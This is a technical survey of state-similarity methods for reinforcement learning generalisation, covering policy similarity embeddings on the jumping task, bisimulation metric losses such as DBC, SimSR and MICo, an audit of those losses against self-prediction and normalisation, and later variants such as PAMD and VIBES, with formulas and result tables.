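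For each training level, the best sequence of actions was computed in advance, and a convolutional network learned to copy those actions from the images. The agent therefore doesn't have to explore, so if it fails on a new level, it has failed to generalise. Each sequence has 57 steps, one of which is a jump, so the 18 levels provide 1,026 examples but only 18 jumps. A network that always moves right would copy 98% of the examples correctly and fail every level.

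*Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) introduced the jumping task. In its version, a grey block 5 pixels wide and 10 tall must jump over a white obstacle 9 pixels wide and 10 tall. If black is 0, grey is 0.5 and white is 1, moving the block one step to the right changes the image by a pixel distance of 2.2. Suppose a second level has the obstacle 5 pixels further right. When the block is at the exact distance for a jump in both levels, the two images require the same action but are 11.2 apart. The frame that needs a jump is therefore five times closer in pixels to the frame just before it, where jumping would be fatal, than to its counterpart in the other level.

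When the agent should jump depends on the distance between the block and the obstacle, but an agent given coordinates won't necessarily use this distance. As Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out, it can subtract one horizontal position from the other, or it can use the obstacle's position to recognise the level and then recall where to jump. Both solutions are perfect on the training levels, but only the first works on new ones. *Before We Adapt* (2026) raises a similar issue for agents that move between rooms. Shifting the whole scene affects distance readings less than it affects position and direction, so some of the drop in performance in a shifted room may come from the choice of observation.

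Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained an agent on 6 of 1,271 levels. It solved all six, but only 36 of the other 1,265 (2.8%). Several changes to the network made no difference. When they placed the game screen at random positions within a larger black frame, the agent solved up to 1,263 of the new levels. These shifts change every absolute position but not the distance to the obstacle, so the agent cannot rely on memorised positions. However, they had to know in advance that this was the right alteration. They also tried to remove information about the level from a hidden layer by training the network so that a second network could not predict the level from that layer. This hid the level but did not improve performance on new levels.

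### Similarity as agreement between future actions

Agarwal and colleagues instead work out which frames correspond from the best policies on the training levels. Their policy similarity metric defines the distance between a state x in one level and a state y in another as

d(x, y) = D(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ × W(next states of x, next states of y).

The first term measures how much the best policy's actions differ between the two states. With a finite set of actions, D is the total variation, which is 0 if the policy makes the same choice in both states and 1 if it makes different choices. The second term, W, is the Wasserstein distance between the possible next states, which is the smallest average d over all ways of matching them up. In the jumping task each action has only one outcome, so W is the distance d between the two next states.

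Because d appears on both sides of the formula, the computation starts with a distance of 0 for every pair and applies the formula repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

Suppose x is two steps before the jump in its level and y is three steps before the jump in another:

| Step | Action from x | Action from y | Contribution to the distance |
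|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | right | 0 |
| 1 | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | jump | right | γ² |
| 3 | right | jump | γ³ |
| 4 onwards | right | right | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the distance is 0.98 + 0.97 = 1.95. If y were also two steps before its jump, the distance would be 0, wherever the obstacles and floors were. The distance between any two frames after the jump is also 0, because the agent only has to keep going right.

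This metric is far from smooth within a level. Just before the jump, two frames in which the block's position differs by one pixel are separated by almost the maximum possible distance of 1.99. The metric groups frames from different levels into large neighbourhoods but keeps successive frames before the jump apart.

### A bound on copied actions

Suppose an agent in a new environment finds, for each state y, the nearest state x̃ in a familiar environment and copies the best action from there. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, starting from y,

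expected sum of γ^t × (disagreement with the best policy at step t) ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × d(x̃, y),

where disagreement is again the total variation. The factor has two parts. A disagreement counts once when it happens, and it may also lead the agent to states that the best policy would not have reached. Later disagreements there can add up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the original one. Together these make 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ), which equals (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

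The disagreement at each step is at most 1, so the discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore informative only when d(x̃, y) is below 1/(1 + γ), or about one half. With γ = 0.99, the maximum sum is 100 and the bound is 199 times the distance. A distance of 0.01 limits the total disagreement to 1.99, while a distance of 0.6 gives a limit of 119, which is above the maximum. In the jumping task, any mismatch involves a jump within 57 steps, so the smallest distance above zero is about 0.56. The bound is thus informative only for exact matches, where the distance is zero and the copied actions are guaranteed to be optimal.

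An agent also could not use this procedure, because finding the nearest state requires the best policy in the new environment. The theorem instead describes what an encoder should do, which is to give an unseen frame a representation close to those of the training frames with the same future actions. Experiments are needed to show whether a network trained on 18 levels does this for the other 268.

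A small disagreement in actions can still greatly reduce the reward, since one badly timed jump ends the episode. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) bounds the lost value directly, using a metric based on rewards and transitions. If the copied policy is optimal in the familiar environment and the agent matches states and actions as closely as possible, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between the worst-matched new state and its nearest familiar one. This guarantee is useful only when the two environments also have similar rewards.

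### Turning the metric into an embedding

To train the encoder, Agarwal and colleagues add a contrastive loss to the imitation loss:

1. They take two training levels and the best trajectory through each.
2. For each frame y in one level, they find the frame x̃ in the other level with the smallest distance. This is its match.
3. They convert distances into similarities between 0 and 1, using Γ(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)/β), where β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
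4. They change the network so that y's embedding is closer to its match than to the other frames of that level.

The loss for one frame is

−log [ Γ(x̃, y)·exp(λs(x̃, y)) / ( Γ(x̃, y)·exp(λs(x̃, y)) + Σ (1 − Γ(x′, y))·exp(λs(x′, y)) ) ],

where s is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, λ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them, and the sum runs over the other frames x′. The result is a policy similarity embedding.

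Unlike in CURL, the match comes from a different level, and the weight 1 − Γ stops the loss from pushing apart frames with the same future actions. Suppose λ is 2 and a frame has four candidates: its match, another frame at distance 0, and two frames far away. If all four have a cosine of 0.5 with the frame, the other frame at distance 0 gets a weight of 0, so the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If the match's cosine rises to 1 and those of the two distant frames fall to −1, the loss drops to 0.04.

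In the jumping task, β was 0.01, so a distance of 0.56 gives a similarity of about e^(−56), which is practically zero. The metric therefore worked almost like a yes-or-no label for whether two frames have the same future actions.

### Results on three splits

Agarwal and colleagues chose the 18 training levels in three ways. In the wide split, they spread the levels across the range of obstacle positions and floor heights, so most test levels lie between training levels. In the narrow split, the training levels are close together, so the agent has to extrapolate. In the random split, they drew new training levels for each run.

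They also tested the embedding with random convolution, an augmentation that passes each image through a layer of random filters. This changes colours and textures but leaves the objects where they are. The table gives the percentage of test levels solved, averaged over 100 runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without augmentation** | | | |
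| Regularisation (dropout and small weights) | 17.8 (2.2) | 10.2 (4.6) | 9.3 (5.4) |
| Policy similarity embedding | 33.6 (10.0) | 9.3 (5.3) | 37.7 (10.4) |
| **With random convolution** | | | |
| Augmentation alone | 50.7 (24.2) | 33.7 (11.8) | 71.3 (15.6) |
| With a reward-based metric | 41.4 (17.6) | 17.4 (6.7) | 33.4 (15.6) |
| With the policy similarity embedding | 87.0 (10.1) | 52.4 (5.8) | 83.4 (10.1) |

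Augmentation alone helped more than the embedding alone, but combining them worked best on every split. On the wide split, the combination solved about 233 of the 268 levels, compared with 136 for augmentation alone.

On the narrow split without augmentation, the embedding did not help. The agent solved 9.3% of the levels with the embedding and 10.2% with regularisation. The contrastive loss aligns frames only from the training levels, so it does not determine where the encoder puts an image unlike any of them. Even with augmentation, the levels the agent solved on this split were close to the training levels. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' general difficulty with extrapolation.

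Each method's settings were selected on 54 levels next to the training levels of the wide split. These 54 are among the 268 test levels, so all the methods' scores on that split are probably a little high. The same settings also worked on the other two splits, which were not used for tuning.

### Why matching rewards did harm

The reward-based metric in the table is a bisimulation metric for the best policy, which uses the same recursion but compares rewards instead of actions. The agent receives 1 for each step and a bonus of 100 at the right edge of the screen, so on a successful run future rewards depend only on the block's distance from that edge. The metric therefore matches frames with the block at the same absolute position. At that position, the block may be approaching the obstacle in one level but already past it in another. Two frames that both need a jump can also be far apart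 under the metric because the bonus comes sooner in one of them. This makes absolute position a poor basis for choosing an action, although it would be a good one for predicting the value of a successful run.

To separate the effect of the metric from that of the contrastive loss, Agarwal and colleagues also tried a squared loss, which trains the Euclidean distance between two embeddings to equal the metric's distance. These are the percentages solved on the wide split with augmentation:

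| Metric | Contrastive loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Future actions | 87.0 | 17.5 |
| Future rewards | 23.1 | 41.4 |

Three of the four combinations did worse than augmentation alone, which scored 50.7%. The contrastive loss seems to impose a metric more effectively than the squared loss, which helps when the metric groups the right frames and hurts when it groups the wrong ones. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the contrastive loss brought together frames in which the agent was the same distance from the obstacle. The squared loss did so only for the frame with the jump, perhaps because matching exact distances is too strict a requirement. Even the right metric is therefore not enough if training fails to place the frames it groups close together in the embedding.

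Even with exact knowledge of rewards and transitions, a method tested by Agarwal and colleagues failed on most levels. The method computes a bisimulation metric for the test levels and copies actions from the nearest training states, without a network. It solved 17.9% of levels on both the wide and narrow splits and 30.9% on the random split. It beat the embedding without augmentation on the narrow split, but only by using information that an agent facing a new level does not have.

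### When colour matters

Random convolution assumes that colour is irrelevant. Agarwal and colleagues broke this assumption by adding levels in which the obstacle's colour determines the best action. The agent has to jump over a red obstacle but run into a green one. They trained it on 18 levels of each colour, using the wide split. Every method solved nearly all the green test levels, but the red ones showed large differences:

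| Method | Red test levels solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 6.2 |
| Regularisation | 19.5 |
| Augmentation with the embedding | 29.8 |
| Embedding alone | 37.9 |

The augmentation had nearly tripled regularisation's score on the original task, but here it hurt performance because it made red and green levels look alike. The embedding needed no new assumption about colour, since the best actions already differ between red and green levels. Its score was still low, so keeping the colours distinct was not enough for it to learn the invariance the task required.

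### The policies behind the metric

The metric requires good policies on the training levels. In the jumping task, Agarwal and colleagues could calculate the best policy exactly. To test how much policy quality matters, they computed the metric from policies that chose the wrong action with probability ε. The embedding generalised almost as well with ε as high as 0.4, but it hurt generalisation at 0.5.

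The formula explains this pattern. The total variation between two such policies is 0 where their best actions agree and 1 − 2ε where they differ, which is still 0.2 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 both policies are completely random, so every pair of frames is at distance 0 and the metric merges all states. The test was fairly lenient, however, because the agent still imitated the correct actions and the errors were random. If a policy consistently jumped at the wrong place in some levels, the metric would align the wrong frames.

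A harder problem arises when a level has several good policies. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the best policy is unique, which is reasonable when only one jump works. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample from the Procgen game Climber. In two of its levels, the hidden states and values were almost the same, but a trained agent's actions differed by an average total variation of 0.44, so matching actions would separate nearly identical situations.

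They tested this by training on recorded play from 200 levels of each of 16 Procgen games and evaluating on new levels. Adding policy similarity embeddings to conservative Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, improved the average score in only 7 games. Their own method ranks the frames of each level by estimated future reward, divides the ranking into seven groups, and trains the encoder to recognise the group. It improved the score in 11 games. Ranking within a level avoids comparing rewards on different scales, but it would still match frames by absolute position in the jumping task. Whether actions or rewards are the better guide therefore depends on which stays the same between levels.

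### Other benchmarks and a later test on robots

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the metric on a linear control problem. Each observation contained 20 useful numbers and between 500 and 10,000 distractors, which predicted the best action in training but changed in new environments. After training on two environments, agents that gave the same representation to observations at near-zero distance scored within 0.03 of the optimum. Three other methods were off by 25 to 33. In this problem, observations at near-zero distance come from the same hidden state, so the agent could learn almost directly from these pairs which numbers to ignore.

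Their third benchmark used six DeepMind Control tasks with videos playing in the background, two videos for training and 30 for testing. This time they had no optimal policies, so they used policies from DrQ, the image-shifting method, after 500,000 steps of training. After another 500,000 steps starting from those policies, DrQ averaged 679 on its own and 739 with the embedding, which improved the score on all six tasks. Matching frames was unusually easy because the same actions had the same result in front of either training video. Reward-based metrics have been tested much more widely with such backgrounds, including in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025).

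*CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to robot arms without computing optimal policies. It compared sequences of 16 actions from human demonstrations, allowing for differences in speed, and trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to images followed by similar sequences. Unlike in the jumping task, the degree of similarity mattered, and performance fell considerably when every matched pair counted equally.

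On five simulated tasks with moving cameras or changing colours, policies that started from this encoder succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 57% for the best alternative. Lee and colleagues also tried the embedding without a policy network, averaging the action sequences of the 64 nearest images in the dataset. This method succeeded 83% of the time across all their simulated tests, including those with a fixed camera, so distance in the embedding was a good basis for choosing actions.

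On three tasks with a real arm and a camera that moved between trials, the policies succeeded in an average of 60% of attempts, with 20 attempts per task, compared with 5% for policies that started from an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. Lee and colleagues used demonstrations only from proficient operators and did not test poor or noisy ones. Performance dropped sharply when the camera was outside the region the demonstrations covered, much as agents in the jumping task failed on levels far from the narrow split's training levels.

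## Distracting backgrounds: embeddings that measure behavioural similarity

Bisimulation metrics compare rewards and transitions, which an agent observes from its first step, so they do not need the good policies that the policy similarity metric requires. One such metric did harm in the jumping task, but bisimulation metrics look better suited to problems where the scene behind a robot changes but the task does not.

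### One robot in front of many videos

Suppose a simulated robot covers 5% of an 84-by-84-pixel image, or about 353 pixels, while a video plays behind it. If only the robot moves, at most 706 pixels change, each by at most 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is at most 26.6. If the robot stays still and each of the other 6,703 pixels becomes lighter or darker by 0.4, the distance is 32.7. The new background changes the image more than any movement of the robot could, although it doesn't affect the task.

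In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues divide the hidden state in such problems into two parts. The task state, such as the robot's joint positions and speeds, responds to actions and determines the reward. The distraction, such as the frame number of a looping video, changes on its own. If the loop has 1,000 frames, every pose of the robot has 1,000 different images, and an encoder that keeps the frame number gives the agent 1,000 copies of the state space to learn. A successor representation would also keep the frame number, because different frames lead to different later frames.

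### The metric as a fixed point

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. This definition is all or nothing, so a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to separate two states completely. In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced it with a graded distance, the bisimulation metric:

d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ × W(next states of x, next states of y) ].

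Here R is the expected reward and W is the Wasserstein distance, with d itself measuring how far probability moves from one state to another. The computation starts with all distances at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly, as for the policy similarity metric.

Take three states. A and A′ show a robot in the same pose in front of two different backgrounds, and G shows it at its goal. In A and A′ the agent earns nothing. If it goes, it reaches G. If it waits, the pose stays the same and the background switches to the other one. In G, both actions earn 1 and leave the agent where it is. With γ = 0.9, the distances develop as follows:

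| Pass | A to A′ | A to G |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 |

A and A′ stay at distance 0 because their rewards match and their next states are either both G or again A and A′. The distance from A to G grows because the formula uses the action that gives the largest distance, which is waiting. An agent that waits in A earns 1 less than one that waits in G, and both stay where they are, so each pass gives 1 plus 0.9 times the previous distance.

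The optimal values are 10 in G and 9 in A, a difference of only 1. The metric puts the two states ten times further apart because it allows for an agent that waits forever. Taking the maximum over all actions is also impractical for a robot with continuous torques. Castro therefore proposed a version in 2020 that follows a single policy π:

d_π(x, y) = |R_π(x) − R_π(y)| + γ × W(next states of x under π, next states of y under π),

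where R_π is the expected reward when π chooses the action. For a policy that always goes, the distance from A to G is 1, exactly the difference in value.

But the policy-tied metric can depend on the background. If the policy goes in A but waits in A′, the next states are G and A, which are 1 apart, so A and A′ are 0.9 apart. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even with an optimal policy. Suppose one action earns 0.9 now and another earns 1 a step later. With γ = 0.9 they are equally good, so an optimal policy may choose between them based on the background, and the metric then separates two images of the same pose. They prove that the distance is zero if the policy's choices do not depend on the distraction, but an agent usually trains the encoder because its policy's choices still do.

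### From distance to value

The reason to expect better generalisation from a bisimulation metric is a bound that Ferns and colleagues proved:

|V\*(x) − V\*(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where V\* is the optimal value function. The proof computes values and distances side by side, starting both at zero. Suppose that after some pass no two values differ by more than the distance between their states. For any action, the rewards differ by |R(x, a) − R(y, a)|. The expected next values differ by at most W, because moving probability between two states changes the expected value by no more than the distance between them. The total for each action therefore differs by no more than the new distance, and so does the total for the best action. The bound then holds after every pass and in the limit.

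The same steps bound the difference in Q-values for each action, so states that are close under the full metric can also share Q-values. The policy-tied version bounds only the differences in state values under its own policy.

If the distances between embeddings equal d, the optimal value function is 1-Lipschitz in the embedding. If the distances are off by up to ε, copying the value of a state at embedding distance 0.3 gives an error of at most 0.3 + ε. The agent can then use one sample for all 1,000 images of a pose, because their embeddings are identical or nearly so. This holds for a new background only if the encoder is also accurate on images with that background.

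### DeepMDP and the metric losses

An agent that learns from images cannot compute the fixed point directly, because it would need the exact transition probabilities and a distance for every pair of images. DeepMDP, the method of Gelada and colleagues, does not use the metric. It trains the encoder φ so that one network can predict the reward, and another the next embedding, from the current embedding and the action. Luo and colleagues call the second task self-prediction, because the encoder produces both the input and the target.

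Gelada and colleagues prove that these two tasks control how values vary with the embedding. For a policy that acts on the embedding and whose value function in the learned model is K-Lipschitz,

|Q(x, a) − Q(y, a)| ≤ K × ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + 2(L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ),

where L_R is the largest error in the predicted reward and L_P is the largest error in the predicted next embedding, measured as a Wasserstein distance. With γ = 0.9, K = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the second term is 0.38. If both errors are zero, two states with the same embedding must have the same values. But the bound does not force the encoder to discard the background, because an encoder that keeps every video frame can also predict rewards and next embeddings perfectly.

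Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds the metric itself as a training target:

1. The agent draws two images from its replay buffer, with the rewards that followed.
2. A transition model predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next embedding for each image.
3. The target is the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the two predictions.
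4. The encoder changes so that the distance between the two embeddings moves towards this target.

Suppose the embeddings are 3 apart, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.7, the predictions are 2 apart and γ is 0.99. The target is 0.5 + 1.98 = 2.48, which is less than 3, so the encoder should move the embeddings closer together. As in temporal-difference learning, the target depends partly on the networks' current predictions. The distance between predictions is quick to compute when they are Gaussian, because the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with independent coordinates is √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²), where μ and σ are their means and standard deviations.

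Later methods each changed a different part of this procedure. DBC-normed caps the length of the embeddings to keep the distances between them from growing without limit. If rewards per step range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, no two states can be more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 apart, so an embedding longer than 50 is unnecessary.

MICo needs no transition model because it compares two states using the next images the agent saw after each. This is equivalent to drawing the two next states independently, so the distance from a state to itself is positive when transitions involve chance. For example, if a state leads with equal probability to two states that are 4 apart, two independent draws of its next state are 2 apart on average. The Wasserstein distance between its next-state distribution and itself is 0.

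SimSR scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance between two embeddings as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so any embedding is at distance 0 from itself. It samples the embeddings of next states from a learned model. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, but the true distances can be far larger, so SimSR can't always reproduce the metric it is meant to learn.

RAP corrects the reward term. The policy-tied metric compares expected rewards, but the agent has only individual samples. If two identical states each earn 0 or 1 with equal probability, their sampled rewards differ by 0.5 on average. RAP takes the average squared difference (0.5 here), subtracts the two reward variances (0.25 each), and takes the square root, which gives the correct difference of 0.

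The table lists the versions that Luo and colleagues tested, which follow the published code.

| Method | How it compares next states | Distance between embeddings | Other prediction tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | No metric | No metric | Reward, next embedding |
| DBC | Gaussian formula | Average over coordinates | Reward, next embedding |
| DBC-normed | Difference between predicted means and spreads | As DBC, with capped length | Reward, next embedding |
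| MICo | Next images from the replay buffer | Length and angle | None |
| SimSR | Samples from a learned model | Cosine | Next embedding |
| RAP | Gaussian formula | Length and angle | Reward, next embedding |

Early results were encouraging. In 2019, Gelada and colleagues reported that DeepMDP recovered the few hidden dimensions of a synthetic environment and greatly improved a standard agent on Atari. Later papers compared DBC, SimSR and RAP on DeepMind Control tasks with greyscale videos in the background, usually with different videos for training and testing. The methods' developers also showed two-dimensional plots in which images of similar states lay close together. But most of the methods combined a metric loss with other losses and normalisation, so a higher score did not show that the metric was responsible.

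### An audit of 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues set out to separate these effects. They compared the five metric methods with DeepMDP and plain soft actor-critic. The tests used 20 DeepMind Control tasks with coordinates and 14 with images:

- **Coordinates with added noise (200 configurations).** The observation includes between 2 and 128 extra random numbers, drawn afresh at every step.
- **Coordinates mixed with noise (30).** A fixed random matrix blends the useful and useless numbers, so that no single input is purely one or the other.
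- **Images with familiar backgrounds (84).** The background is plain, a photograph or a video, each of the last two in grey or colour, or random noise in every pixel.
- **Images with new backgrounds (56).** The agent trains with one set of backgrounds and meets another in the test.

Each coordinate configuration had 12 runs and each image configuration had 5, with about 2 million steps per run.

They also measured directly how well each encoder removed the distraction. The denoising factor is

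(N − P)/(N + P),

where P is the average distance between embeddings of the same task state with different distractions, and N is the average distance between embeddings of two randomly chosen observations. If P is 1 and N is 4, the factor is 0.6. A perfect encoder has P = 0 and scores 1. An encoder that places two images of one pose as far apart as any other two scores 0.

SimSR did best on most coordinate tasks, and RAP on most image tasks. DBC, the usual baseline in this field, consistently did worst. Soft actor-critic and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task, although earlier comparisons often left them out.

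RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning. Its published settings give a weight of 10⁻⁶ to the part of the distance that depends on the angle between embeddings. Luo and colleagues observe that this "almost disables metric learning". RAP also used twice as many features as most of the other methods, and a different learning rate.

The greyscale videos the field had relied on were an easy test, since they barely lowered the scores of soft actor-critic and DeepMDP compared with a plain background. Random noise in every pixel was the hardest of the familiar backgrounds. When the backgrounds changed between training and testing, every method performed poorly with still photographs, probably because they offer less variety than videos. Colour videos lowered scores much more than grey ones.

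### Where the gains came from

SimSR differs from most of the others in its normalisation, so Luo and colleagues tested whether normalisation also helps the other methods. They added layer normalisation to the encoder's output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the embedding's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and offset. The table gives the average score over six coordinate tasks, from balancing a pole to making a one-legged robot hop.

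| Method | Original encoder | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

This change alone more than doubled DeepMDP's score, which then matched SimSR's even though DeepMDP uses no metric loss. SimSR already normalised its embeddings and did not improve. The image encoders had layer normalisation from the start, and removing it made every method perform substantially worse. A separate test on SimSR showed that self-prediction was crucial to its performance on noisy coordinates.

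These comparisons still train one encoder on several losses. The denoising factor also depends on the policy, since an agent that keeps returning to a few poses can easily get a high factor. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder that had no influence on the agent. A soft actor-critic agent collected the data using its own encoder, and the second encoder learned from the same data using only the metric loss. For methods that need a transition model, they trained the model on the second encoder's output but did not let the model's loss update that encoder.

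The metric loss alone removed some of the noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Layer normalisation improved the self-predicting encoder greatly and the metric encoders only modestly. Adding a metric loss to an encoder that already had self-prediction generally did not raise its denoising factor. Luo and colleagues conclude that the metric loss by itself brings only a marginal benefit.

An earlier evaluation that Luo and colleagues cite supports this finding. In *Learning representations for pixel-based control*, Tomar and colleagues (2021) tested representation methods on Atari and on six DeepMind Control tasks with distracting images. Their simple baseline, which predicted only the reward and the next embedding, outperformed DBC.

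However, the isolated test does not show which loss would better filter out a video, because its six coordinate tasks used noise that was new at every step. This noise is unpredictable, so an encoder can make its next embedding easier to predict by leaving it out. But each frame of a video resembles the one before, so self-prediction gives the encoder no reason to drop the video.

Metric losses may have the same weakness. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested a bisimulation encoder with both kinds of noise. The embedding varied much more with the noise when the noise was correlated over time. The transition model's sensitivity followed almost the same curve, so the paper identifies that model as the main source of the problem. This fits how the target works, because if the predicted next embeddings contain the background, the target distance does too, and the encoder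 learns to preserve it. The exact metric would not depend on the background, so this failure comes from the approximation.

### A better distance, but no test without one

Researchers have continued to develop bisimulation methods since the audit. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, argue that the earlier methods measured distance between embeddings too rigidly. Euclidean distance gives every direction the same weight everywhere, although a direction may matter for the task in one region and reflect only the background in another. Their distance is

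√((z − z′)ᵀ G(z, z′) (z − z′)),

where z and z′ are the embeddings and a network computes the matrix G for each pair. G is positive definite, so different embeddings always have a positive distance, and its diagonal entries add up to 1, which stops the network from simply rescaling everything. If two embeddings differ by 3 in one direction and 4 in another, their Euclidean distance is 5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make it 3.1, while 0.1 and 0.9 make it 3.9.

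Roh and colleagues put this distance into a version of DBC with deterministic predictions and left the rest unchanged. These are average scores over five runs:

| Task | DBC | DBC with the new distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah, run | 350 | 524 |
| Finger, spin | 630 | 860 |
| Hopper, hop | 33 | 181 |

The new distance also improved agents built on MICo and SimSR, and it improved performance on the cheetah task with colour-shifted videos in the background. On that task, versions of the distance that could only reweight individual coordinates did worse than the version with a full matrix.

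The metric loss can become small without any improvement in the embedding. In a further test, Roh and colleagues froze an encoder and trained only the distance function. An unrestricted network soon matched the target almost perfectly, but when they used this network in an agent, the agent's score on the walker fell sharply. With PAMD's restricted distance, the error stayed well above zero until the encoder could change too.

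PAMD therefore isolates the choice of distance, which the audit did not examine in this way. But every agent in these comparisons had a metric loss, so the comparisons don't show whether the improved metric adds anything to self-prediction with normalisation. The largest gains were over DBC, the weakest baseline in the audit.

### Bisimulation without rewards

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) applies a bisimulation loss to planning. The agent predicts the results of different action sequences and picks the one that should end closest to a goal image. It starts with features from DINOv2, a large, frozen image network trained without labels. A small encoder reduces each of 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32. The loss omits the reward term to avoid tying the embedding to one task, and trains the distance between two embeddings to equal γ times the distance between the predicted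 next ones.

Without rewards, the only fixed point is a distance of zero between all states. In the three-state example, the distance between A and G would be zero, because every distance would have to equal 0.9 times another distance. The loss alone therefore favours an encoder that gives every image the same embedding. Toso and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on embeddings that vary too little. They found that the direction in which DINOv2 features vary most mainly reflects the background, so after an initial period they exempt the direction of greatest variation from the penalty.

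The tests used a maze and a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. For each, the table gives the success rate with the original background, then the average relative drop over four new backgrounds and one with moving dots. A negative drop is an improvement. DINO-WM is the same kind of planner without the bisimulation encoder.

| Agent | Maze: success | Maze: drop | Block: success | Block: drop |
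|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% | 48% | 47.6% |
| DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% | – | – |
| JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% | 36% | 7.8% |

The block agents trained on only 1,000 samples. JEPA-Bisim succeeded less often than DINO-WM with the original background, but it averaged about 33% over the altered backgrounds, compared with 25% for DINO-WM. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by two percentage points.

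The gain in robustness is large, but its cause is unclear. JEPA-Bisim differs from DINO-WM in its bisimulation loss, its penalty and its much smaller embedding, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Toso and colleagues' plots suggest that the penalty matters a great deal. After 50 rounds of training with the bisimulation loss and the standard penalty, the model still separated images of the same maze position by background. After 40 more rounds with the new penalty, it grouped them together better.

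### Methods that borrow the theory

In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use bisimulation to explain their method, T2RD, but don't train with a metric loss. Their encoder splits each embedding into content and style, and only the content goes to the policy. During training, the agent alters each image by mixing in an unrelated photograph or applying a random filter. The first of three losses penalises changes in content after the alteration, the second penalises errors in reconstructing the original embedding from the altered image's content and the original's style, and the third penalises errors in predicting the content at the next step from the altered image's content and the action.

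The agent trains with a plain background and is then tested with new colours or videos. T2RD had the best score in 9 of 15 combinations of task and test. With the hardest videos, it scored 725 on the cartpole task, compared with 544 for the next best method. But its average over all five tasks with those videos was 703, below the 748 of SGQN, which trains the agent to focus on the pixels that matter most to its value estimates.

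Wang and colleagues argue that the three losses and the critic's reward signal together make distances between contents approximate a bisimulation metric. Their bound on the value error assumes that this approximation is good, but the scores do not test that assumption. Mixing photographs into the images also directly trains the encoder to ignore backgrounds. If anything, T2RD supports the audit, since self-prediction is one of its main components.

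*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses which states an agent should visit. It builds on the policy-tied metric and the usual squared loss between embedding distance and target. A higher score could come from a better embedding or from better data, so the score alone can't show whether the metric loss improved the embedding. Testing that would require training the encoder with and without the metric loss on the same data.

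### Removing one term at a time

The closest thing to such a test comes from a method without any distance. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, return to the original all-or-nothing definition. Their method, VIBES, replaces the part of Dreamer that learns a model of the environment. The encoder learns to make rewards predictable and to increase

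log [ p(next embedding | embedding, action) / p(next embedding | full history, action) ].

The probability in the denominator comes from a separate network, the adversary, which predicts the next embedding from everything the agent has seen. If the encoder has discarded information that helps predict the next embedding, the adversary predicts it better than is possible from the current embedding alone, and the ratio falls. With a perfect adversary, the average is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the current embedding is as informative about the next one as the whole history is.

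Each embedding is a vector of length 1 with a little random noise added, so it can carry only a limited amount of information. This limit pushes the encoder to discard the background; the objective itself does not penalise the encoder for keeping it.

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks of the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play behind the robot, the robot changes colour and the camera moves. The scores are averages after 500,000 steps, measured with videos that the agents had not seen in training.

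| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method | 599 |
| VIBES trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

Without the adversary, VIBES predicts only rewards and next embeddings, much like DeepMDP, and its embeddings are normalised to a fixed length. This version matched the best earlier method, as the audit would lead us to expect. Adding the adversary raised the score by 95 points, so on these tasks a loss derived from bisimulation did improve on self-prediction and normalisation. Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary helps most when the image hides part of the task state, for example when the video obscures the robot.

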